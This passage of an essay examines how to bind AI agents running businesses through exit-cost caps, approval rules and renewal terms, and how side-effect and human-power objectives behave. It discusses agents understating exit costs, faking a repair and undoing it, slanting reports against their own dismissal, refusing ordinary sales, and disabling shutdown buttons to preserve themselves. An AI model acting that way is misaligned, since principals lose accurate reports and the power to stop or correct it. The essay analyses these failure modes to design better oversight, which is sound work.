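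These figures are from before DORA, so they can't show whether it works. But under European guidelines, banks were supposed to have exit strategies from 2019, and the share of functions that were hard to move still rose. By the banks' own assessment, 12% of their critical contracts did not comply with the guidelines.

Some banks are spending money to make it easier to leave their suppliers. AsiaOne's *European, Asian banks to boost spending on 'data repatriation' to loosen dependence* (2026) reports that large European and Asian banks plan to raise spending on data repatriation by 51% a year to rely less on American cloud companies. Britain has also chosen to supervise the suppliers, and in July it designated Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical to its financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026).

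### Terms for an agent's mandate

A principal can adapt these tools to an AI agent. The most useful term would probably be a cap on the total exit cost outstanding at the renewal date. If the cap is K, the principal can stop on that date for K or less, whatever has happened by then, so it will continue only if it expects to lose less than K. As long as the figures are right, K is the most it can expect to lose from that date on. A principal that gives its agent a budget of $100,000 and a cap of $80,000 risks $180,000 in total.

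Many companies limit how much an employee may spend on a purchase without asking, but such a limit can miss the commitments that matter most. Suppose the repair shop's agent must ask before making any purchase over $10,000. It wants to buy a used van for $18,000, which the shop could resell for $15,000 at the six-month renewal. A bicycle brand also offers to install display racks for free if the shop sells only that brand's parts for three years. If the shop leaves early, it must repay the racks' value of $24,000, less one thirty-sixth for each month that has passed.

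| | Purchase price | If the company closes the shop after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used van | $18,000 | Receives $15,000 |
| Display racks | $0 | Pays $20,000 |

The agent has to ask about the van, which is easy to get rid of, but can accept the racks without asking. An exit-cost cap gives the opposite result. With the rolling lease, the shop already has exit costs of $70,000 for severance and refunds. The racks would bring the total to $90,000, so an agent with a cap of $80,000 would have to ask first. The van would not count toward the cap. The company shouldn't subtract the van's resale value from the total either, because an agent that estimated that value too high would have room under the cap for more contracts.

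The mandate should also require approval for any commitment that outlasts it. This rule is easy to apply because contracts usually include an end date, while exit costs may take some work to estimate. It would have covered the two-year software contract and the promise of free lifetime bicycle adjustments. It would also cover every permanent hire, so the principal may want to exempt commitments it can end within a month for less than, say, $500. Before asking for approval, the agent could follow New Zealand's order and try to defer the commitment or find a short-term arrangement.

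The limits should tighten as the renewal approaches. A two-year contract can usually wait three weeks with little harm, and by then the principal may have decided not to renew the mandate. A late commitment also leaves more to pay after the renewal date. If the agent signs a one-year contract for $1,000 a month one month into a six-month mandate, the principal still owes $7,000 at the renewal. If it signs one month before the renewal, the principal owes $11,000. The principal might let the agent add $20,000 of exit cost without asking in the first three months, $5,000 in the next two and nothing in the last. Gradual limits like these give an agent less reason to rush than the government of Victoria had before its single cutoff date.

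To enforce these limits and exit terms, the principal needs a list of open commitments, like the register that DORA requires. Each entry should give the exit cost as estimated on the day the agent signed, the cost of leaving now and at the renewal date, the last day for giving notice, and the name of someone outside the project who can confirm the figures. An agent that wants to sign a contract has a reason to underestimate the exit cost so that it fits under the cap, and anyone who wants the project to continue has a reason to overestimate it at renewal. If the figure has risen since the signing, the principal should ask why. For the largest commitments, it can ask the supplier what it would charge to end the contract.

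Finally, the principal should keep enough money for winding down in an account that the agent can't use. At 6% interest, a reserve of $70,000 costs the repair shop about $2,100 for six months. The reserve doesn't reduce the exit cost, but without it a company may keep a losing shop open because it can't afford severance. If each new commitment also moves money from the agent's budget into the reserve, the agent has a reason to prefer contracts that are cheap to exit, since they leave it more to spend. A company with a hundred agents can hold less than the sum of their exit costs because it will rarely stop them all at once, though a recession could close many of its shops in the same month.

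### Ways around the terms

An agent can't get around a cap on the total by splitting a large commitment into small ones, but it can choose contracts whose exit costs the cap doesn't count. Suppose a supplier charges nothing to customers who leave by June 30, the renewal date, and $50,000 to those who leave later. The list would show an exit cost of zero, yet the company would owe $50,000 if it decided to leave a week late. The cap should also count the cost of leaving in the first few weeks after the renewal date. If a company has several agents, each could stay under its own cap while their combined commitments exceed what the company can afford, so someone has to add up the totals.

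Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a contract above the cap can still bind the company if the company's conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe the agent could sign it. The company should therefore also tell its suppliers about the cap, or use software that prevents the agent from signing anything above it.

Approval works only if the approver has time to consider each decision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around a model can stop an agent at checkpoints until a person approves its next step. It also warns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. If an agent like Luna sent its manager 30 decisions a day and each took ten minutes to check, the manager would need five hours a day and would probably start approving them without reading them.

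An exit-cost cap helps limit approval requests because most daily decisions, such as ordering candles, add almost nothing to the total cost of exit. If requests still pile up, the principal should raise the threshold for approval, since it is better to examine three contracts a week carefully than to skim thirty a day. A request that nobody answers should count as refused, so someone else needs the power to approve requests when the manager is on vacation, or work can stall.

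A freeze on lasting commitments can also block useful ones. If it covers the last month of every six-month mandate, the agent can't hire permanent staff for a sixth of the year, and good candidates may go elsewhere. As under the caretaker conventions, routine work can continue and short extensions can cover most gaps. The principal can also decide early, at the end of the fifth month. If it extends the mandate, the agent can start making longer commitments again at once, and if not, the agent has a month to wind down.

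Dependencies are harder to limit because ending them often incurs no charge. Counting only contractual charges would have put the Post Office's cost of leaving Horizon at zero. Time may be a better measure here than money. The repair shop's owner could require that the shop be able to reopen within three days of losing its agent. Twice a year, the owner could switch the agent off and have a person or another agent run the shop from the records. The shop would lose some sales, but without such a test the owner would know as little about the exit plan as the Swiss authorities knew about theirs. The mandate can also include a transition period like DORA's, in which the old agent keeps working while its replacement takes over.

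The terms also depend on the agent's conduct, since the principal relies on the agent to list its commitments fully and accurately.

### When the principal should be bound

Some partners will invest in a relationship only if the other side can't easily walk away. Paul Joskow found evidence of this in a 1987 study of nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. The two sides agreed on longer contracts when they had made investments that would be worth much less with any other partner, such as a power plant built next to a mine.

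Suppose the repair shop wants a manufacturer to make a special part for electric bicycles. The manufacturer would have to spend $30,000 on tools that are useless for anything else, and would then earn $2,000 a month from the shop. Over two years, it would gain $18,000. If the shop closed after six months and paid nothing more, it would lose $18,000. A manufacturer that thinks the shop is more likely to close than to stay open will refuse the deal.

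The company could persuade the manufacturer by committing itself for two years. It could also promise to pay whatever part of the tools' cost the manufacturer hasn't yet earned back if it leaves early. That would be $18,000 after six months and nothing after fifteen. This would protect the manufacturer's investment and still let the company stop. The $18,000 would count toward the cap like any other exit cost. The falling ceiling in US government contracts works much the same way.

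If the agent could never exceed a cap on exit costs, it would sometimes have to accept a worse deal. When the chance of bad news is only 10%, the long lease on the repair shop is worth $19,000 more on average than the rolling one, but it would bring the shop's exit costs to $190,000. The agent should therefore have to ask the principal before exceeding the cap, and the principal should sometimes agree.

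Limits can also help an agent negotiate. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who can't make a concession may get better terms than one who can. A landlord who knows that the agent can't sign for more than six months may offer a short lease they would not otherwise have offered. The landlord may also choose another tenant, so this works best when the premises have been empty for a while.

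Some goals take much longer than any sensible mandate. A drug company that enrolls patients in a five-year trial can't promise them treatment for only six months at a time, and if the trial stopped early, money would be poor compensation for a patient who needs the drug. Here the principal should make the long commitment itself, after considering what would happen if it later wanted to stop. Andon Labs did something similar when it signed the San Francisco lease before Luna started work. The drug company could still give its agent a six-month mandate and replace the agent at any renewal without abandoning the patients.

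## How an agent can be designed to keep options open

Limits and exit terms apply only to commitments the principal thought of in advance. An agent running a shop makes dozens of decisions a day that no cap or approval rule covers, and these also affect how freely the principal can decide whether to renew its mandate. AI developers try to shape such decisions with written rules, and researchers have tried mathematical objectives.

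### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope before the agent works on its own. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time and money it may use, and when it must stop to ask. The Model Spec suggests recording the scope in a form with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. An agent that could do better with a wider scope must ask for one, even if going beyond the agreed scope is plainly in the user's interest.

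When a scope's shutdown timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If it has delegated work, it must make sure that its sub-agents and any outside parties keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop.

Within its scope, the agent should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. It should prefer steps it can undo itself to steps the user would have to undo. For example, if asked to clean up an inbox, it should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. Before an irreversible step, it should prepare in case the plan fails or someone shuts it down abruptly. It can back up data, do a dry run, and write down what it has done and how to reverse it.

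OpenAI added these rules on September 12, 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list three later updates to the Model Spec, the latest on August 18, 2026, but their main changes concern other subjects, such as teenagers and mental health. The rules are also less strict in practice than on paper. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model should balance reversibility against finishing the task quickly and effectively, and that production models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

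Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document relies more on explanation than on forms and timers. It says Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which mostly means not undermining appropriate human oversight. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting for a human, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always behave as the document intends.

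### Stopping the agent without stopping the bills

These rules mainly protect the principal's power to stop the agent, and the two-year software contract from the first section satisfies them. Accounting software is within the agent's scope, the $4,800 due during the mandate may well fit the budget, and the company can cancel at any time by paying the rest. When the timer runs out, the agent stops, but the company still owes $14,400.

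A careful agent might still hesitate, because OpenAI tells its models to avoid unexpected, lasting harm that the user might not have meant to allow, and a bill for 18 months of unused software would probably count. But an agent that checks only whether a step is reversible will find that it is, and sign. The agent also needs to check what reversing the step would cost and who would pay. A principal could enter a maximum exit cost in the field for additional details on OpenAI's form.

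Read literally, OpenAI's rule about requests to stop requires even those the agent hires to stop when the principal says so. The cabinetmaker in the kitchen example would have to stop work but could still charge the $4,000 cancellation fee, because the rule doesn't settle who pays. The termination clause in US government contracts settles both who must stop and who pays.

### Penalties for closing off options

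The idea of an agent that preserves options predates today's language-model agents. Researchers used to illustrate the need for such an agent with a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room because its instructions don't mention vases. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so researchers looked for a general penalty on closing off options.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed one in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*. Let R(s, x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it can do so at once. Let s be the state the agent has brought about and s′ a baseline, such as the state if it had done nothing. The penalty is

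d = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where the sum runs over all n possible states x. The agent maximizes its reward for the task minus β × d, and the designer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is large. Moving a chair costs almost nothing because the agent can move it back.

We can use the same formula to compare the repair shop's two leases. Suppose the company will have $100,000 in the bank at the renewal. It may want to keep the shop where it is, move it to another street for $20,000, or close it with no debts left. Let R be 1 if the company can afford the change and 0 if it can't.

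| What the company may want | Cost with the rolling lease | R | Cost with the long lease | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | $0 | 1 | $0 | 1 |
| Move | $20,000 | 1 | $140,000 | 0 |
| Close | $70,000 | 1 | $190,000 | 0 |

With the rolling lease as the baseline, the long lease closes off two of the three options, so d is 2/3. It also saves $30,000 if the shop stays. An agent that counts this saving as its reward will sign the long lease only if β × 2/3 is less than $30,000, so β must be below $45,000.

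The penalty reflects the exit cost here only because the company is short of cash. If the company had $200,000 in the bank, it could afford all three options under either lease, and the penalty would be zero even though closing would still cost $120,000 more under the long lease. The formula also doesn't include how likely the company is to want each option, so with β at $50,000, the agent would refuse the long lease even if the chance of bad news were 1%.

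Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looked at goals instead of states. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real one and penalized any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve auxiliary goal i, and λ plays the same role as β. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that made itself the only one able to run a shop's booking system would gain the power to achieve many possible goals, so it would incur a penalty for entrenching itself. The penalty would also apply if it acquired any other useful ability. In small grid worlds, this penalty prevented damage even when the researchers chose the auxiliary goals at random.

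In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping options open. Besides its reward for the current task, the agent earns

β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that its next task will be i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well it could do that task from state s. The probabilities allow a more sensible choice of lease. Treat good and bad news as the two possible futures, and let V be the company's best result in each. If p is the chance of bad news, the sum is 200,000(1 − p) − 150,000p for the long lease and 170,000(1 − p) − 70,000p for the rolling one. The rolling lease wins when p exceeds 27%, the same threshold as before. An agent that knows all these figures can simply calculate option value, so these objectives are most useful when it doesn't.

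### How the penalties misfire

A reward for preserving future options can make an agent interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi away. A shop agent with this objective might refuse to sell its last bicycle, because it couldn't use the bicycle for future tasks after the sale.

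To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues gave credit for a future task only as far as the agent could also have done it after doing nothing. In a predictable world, this replaces Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′). Since

min(a, b) = b − max(b − a, 0)

and the agent can't change s′, this is relative reachability in another form, with tasks in place of states. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gains nothing by saving it.

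However, if an agent is penalized for differences between the actual world and one in which it never acted, it can have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so once the agent has its reward, it may be able to reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a shop agent might repair the booking system, report success and then break the system again.

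Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back, but it also has no reason to clean up after itself. The security contract renews unless the company gives notice by mid-October, so an agent that does nothing on the last day lets it renew and receives no penalty. The agent may be penalized for cancelling, because that changes what would otherwise happen.

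Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing will crash. If an agent's side effects are measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car hardly matters. Stopping partway through a job can also cause harm. If roofers hired by an agent have removed the old tiles, it is safer to put on the new ones than to stop and let the rain in. A shutdown timer can expire when half of a company's customer records are in one database and half in another. A better default would be for the agent to continue to the nearest point where it can safely stop. Keeping backups and writing down how to reverse each step, as OpenAI advises, creates more such points.

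Finally, a heavy penalty can stop the agent from doing anything worthwhile. If the company had only $50,000 in the bank, it couldn't afford the $70,000 cost of closing a shop, even with the rolling lease. Opening a shop would then remove an option the company has without one, and an agent with a high enough β would never open it. Designers can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, which is practical in a grid world but expensive with real leases.

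Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took the method beyond the smallest grid worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Their agents completed tasks about as well as ordinary ones and did less damage. But a more basic limitation remained for a principal facing a renewal. These measures track the agent's options, and a human's options may be quite different, as Heitzig and Potham point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). An agent may be confident that it could find another tenant for the shop, but that doesn't help the company much once the agent's mandate has ended.

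### Agents that maximize human power

Heitzig and Potham propose an agent that increases people's power to achieve whatever they might want, without guessing what they do want. Let C be the probability that a person achieves a given goal, reduced somewhat if it takes a long time. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Someone who can achieve any of three goals for certain has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The bicycle company with $100,000 would have 1.6 bits under the rolling lease and, under the long one, zero. Squaring C favors reliable options, so two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth nothing. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula's general form from a list of axioms and give separate arguments for the exponent 2.

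They then combine the power of everyone the agent affects:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This gives the most weight to people with the least power. If ξ is 1, the agent can't make up for taking one person's last bit of power by anything it does for another person who has a single bit. The agent therefore serves other people as well as its principal. If closing the repair shop left a mechanic with no good choices, the agent might keep it open no matter how much freedom closing it would give the owner. The public-spirited lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model was reluctant to stop projects for a similar reason.

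Most predictions about how such an agent would behave come from simplified models. In one, a person chooses between two commands but makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when choosing and when confirming. If the confirmation doesn't match, they start again. With a small discount for delay, their chance of getting what they want is 89.1% if the agent obeys at once, 96.4% if it asks for confirmation once and 95.8% if it asks twice, so it asks once. In an earlier version of the theory, the agent asked twice in a similar example. An agent should probably ask for confirmation before signing a lease but not before placing a tenth order of candles.

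The predictions about shutdown are more worrying. Pausing the agent removes its help for a while, and destroying it removes that help for good. In a model with a button for each, the agent usually keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In a simulation where a person had 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it, the agent kept the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step was below about 1 in 11. The more the person relies on the agent, the more likely the agent is to disable both buttons.

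Heitzig and Potham expect this agent to protect its own existence, and ending its mandate for good is closer to destroying it than to pausing it. The agent would therefore have the most reason to resist when its principal depended on it most. If a successor could take over immediately, the principal would lose little by ending the mandate, so the agent would have little reason to resist.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume, at every step, that it may soon stop working. This gives the agent a reason to train the staff and avoid software that only it understands. If the agent's mandate is up for renewal on June 30, the principal can instruct it to prepare as if it will be gone on July 1, even if the principal will probably keep it.

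So far, the theory has had only a small test. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an agent trained in a grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. The agent didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The test involved no money or contracts, and nobody relied on the agent afterward.

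In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs that people had written. The assistant learned to continue only while the probability of the whole continuation stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and the next four words have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%. The first three words have a combined probability of about 50%, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 20%, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

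In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. They also deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted.

The same method could fail badly with contracts, because a predictable step isn't necessarily harmless. Most small businesses buy accounting software, and many sign the supplier's standard terms, so a language model may predict a two-year contract with automatic renewal as the next step. An agent trained this way might ask its principal about the color of the shop sign but accept the contract without asking. The contract would also be harder to undo than a bad code suggestion, which a programmer can delete in a second.

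### Promises to the principal and promises to outsiders

Heitzig and Potham's agent is meant to keep people's options open, and it makes binding commitments whenever it can because they let people know what their choices will do. Suppose an agent gives the shop's owner two buttons, one to extend the shop's contracts and one to wind them down. If the agent labels the buttons and commits to doing what the labels say, the owner can get either result for certain, and their power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Without labels, the owner has a 50% chance of getting the result they want, and their power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25), or −1 bit.

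In the 2025 version of the theory, the agent assumes that people expect the worst of anything it hasn't ruled out, so it gains by ruling things out. Heitzig and Potham later proved a more general result. An agent that can bind itself at the start does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who doesn't mind whether the agent commits, and it doesn't include third parties such as a landlord.

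An agent can keep its owner's options open by making promises to the owner that limit what the agent can do. If it promises to close the shop and hand over its records by June 30 whenever the owner asks before June 1, the owner can accept a job in another city. A promise to a landlord usually has the opposite effect, because it limits what the owner can do with the company's money. If the agent promises the landlord that the company will stay for two years, the owner may have to turn the job down.

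Normally, only the party that received a promise can cancel it. If a buyer for the shop turns up in June, the owner can release the agent from its promise to close. But only the landlord can release the company from its lease, and the landlord may want to be paid for that.

Some promises to outsiders give the principal more choice. The manufacturer in the previous section won't make a special part for electric bicycles unless the company promises to cover the cost of its tools, so the shop can't offer the part without that promise. A promise to the principal can limit the principal's choice if the principal can't cancel it. An agent that made an irrevocable commitment to finish a database would keep spending after the owner had lost interest. The principal should therefore be able to waive the agent's commitments to it.

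Maximizing everyone's power doesn't settle which contracts to sign, because the long lease also helps the landlord, who can plan better with a tenant committed for two years. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that suits a principal better, in which the agent pursues its principal's goals only in ways that don't reduce people's overall power in the long run. When comparing leases, such an agent would weigh the owner's options first, but it wouldn't be free to strand the mechanics.

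### What an agent can do before a renewal

An agent can keep stopping affordable in several ways that need no new mathematics. One is to work out what leaving a contract would cost before signing it. For the two-year software contract, the agent should calculate the total cost both if the work continues and if it ends at six months. It can also ask the supplier for a third offer, such as the two-year price with a right to leave at six months for $2,000.

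| | Work ends at six months | Work continues for two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling contract | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Two-year contract | $19,200 | $19,200 |
| Two-year contract with a right to leave | $6,800 | $19,200 |

Between the first two offers, the rolling contract is better if the chance of stopping exceeds 27%. If the supplier agrees to the third, the agent hardly needs to estimate that chance, because this offer is within $800 of the cheapest in both cases. A developer could easily test whether agents choose well between the first two offers by giving an agent a six-month mandate, varying the stated chance of renewal, and checking whether the agent switches to the rolling contract when that chance falls below about 73%.

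The agent can also time its contracts around the date its mandate comes up for renewal. If a contract renews automatically, the agent should ask the principal whether to keep it before the last day for giving notice. Having every contract expire on the mandate's renewal date is risky, because a landlord who knows the company has nowhere else to go can raise the rent. It is safer for contracts to run a few weeks past that date and include a right to extend at a fixed price. Experience with government contracts supports exit clauses and short extensions, though nobody appears to have tested whether agents arrange them without being told to.

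Large projects are easier to stop if the agent finishes them in usable stages. Suppose an agent can move all the records to a database at once for $80,000, and the database will be worth $100,000, but nobody can use it until the move is finished. The agent could instead move one branch's records at a time, in four stages that each cost $22,000 and are worth $25,000 on their own.

| | All at once | In four stages |
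| --- | --- | --- |
| Project finished | +$20,000 | +$12,000 |
| Stopped halfway | −$40,000 | +$6,000 |

Working in stages costs $8,000 more if the project is finished and saves $46,000 if the principal stops it halfway, so it saves money on average if the chance of stopping there is above about 15%. The principal also finds out after the first branch whether the estimate was right. Some projects, such as a bridge, have no usable stages, and for these the principal should decide at the start whether it is prepared to pay for the whole thing.

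An agent should keep a handover file ready throughout its mandate, listing open promises, passwords, the reasons for odd exceptions in the software, and the next step in each project. It can test the file with little effort by giving it to a new copy of itself that has no memory of the work and asking that copy to order parts or issue a refund. This won't catch everything, since the copy may share habits with the agent that a different model or a human manager wouldn't. In the closest experiment, by Chen and colleagues, coding agents wasted far fewer steps when they had an explicit way to hand a blocked task to a human. The experiment tested whether agents would hand over work, but not whether anyone could have taken it over.

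When its mandate is up for renewal, the agent should present stopping as a plan with a cost and a date. A report that describes next year's projects in detail but mentions closing in a single line makes continuing look like the only serious option. For the repair shop with the long lease, the report should list a three-month renewal alongside closing at once and running for two more years. The three-month renewal is by far the cheapest, but the owner can choose it only if the agent has looked for another tenant.

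The agent's list of options should be short. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a longer list leads to more mistakes, so the best number of options is higher for people who more reliably pick the one they want. The model can't be used to decide whether a particular principal should see three options or six. There is also no direct evidence that agents present their own dismissal fairly. The Behavioural Insights Team's trial didn't test this, because its assistant had no stake in the decisions it judged. To check an agent's report, a principal could ask a second agent to estimate the cost of the plan for stopping from the original contracts, before showing it the first agent's recommendation.
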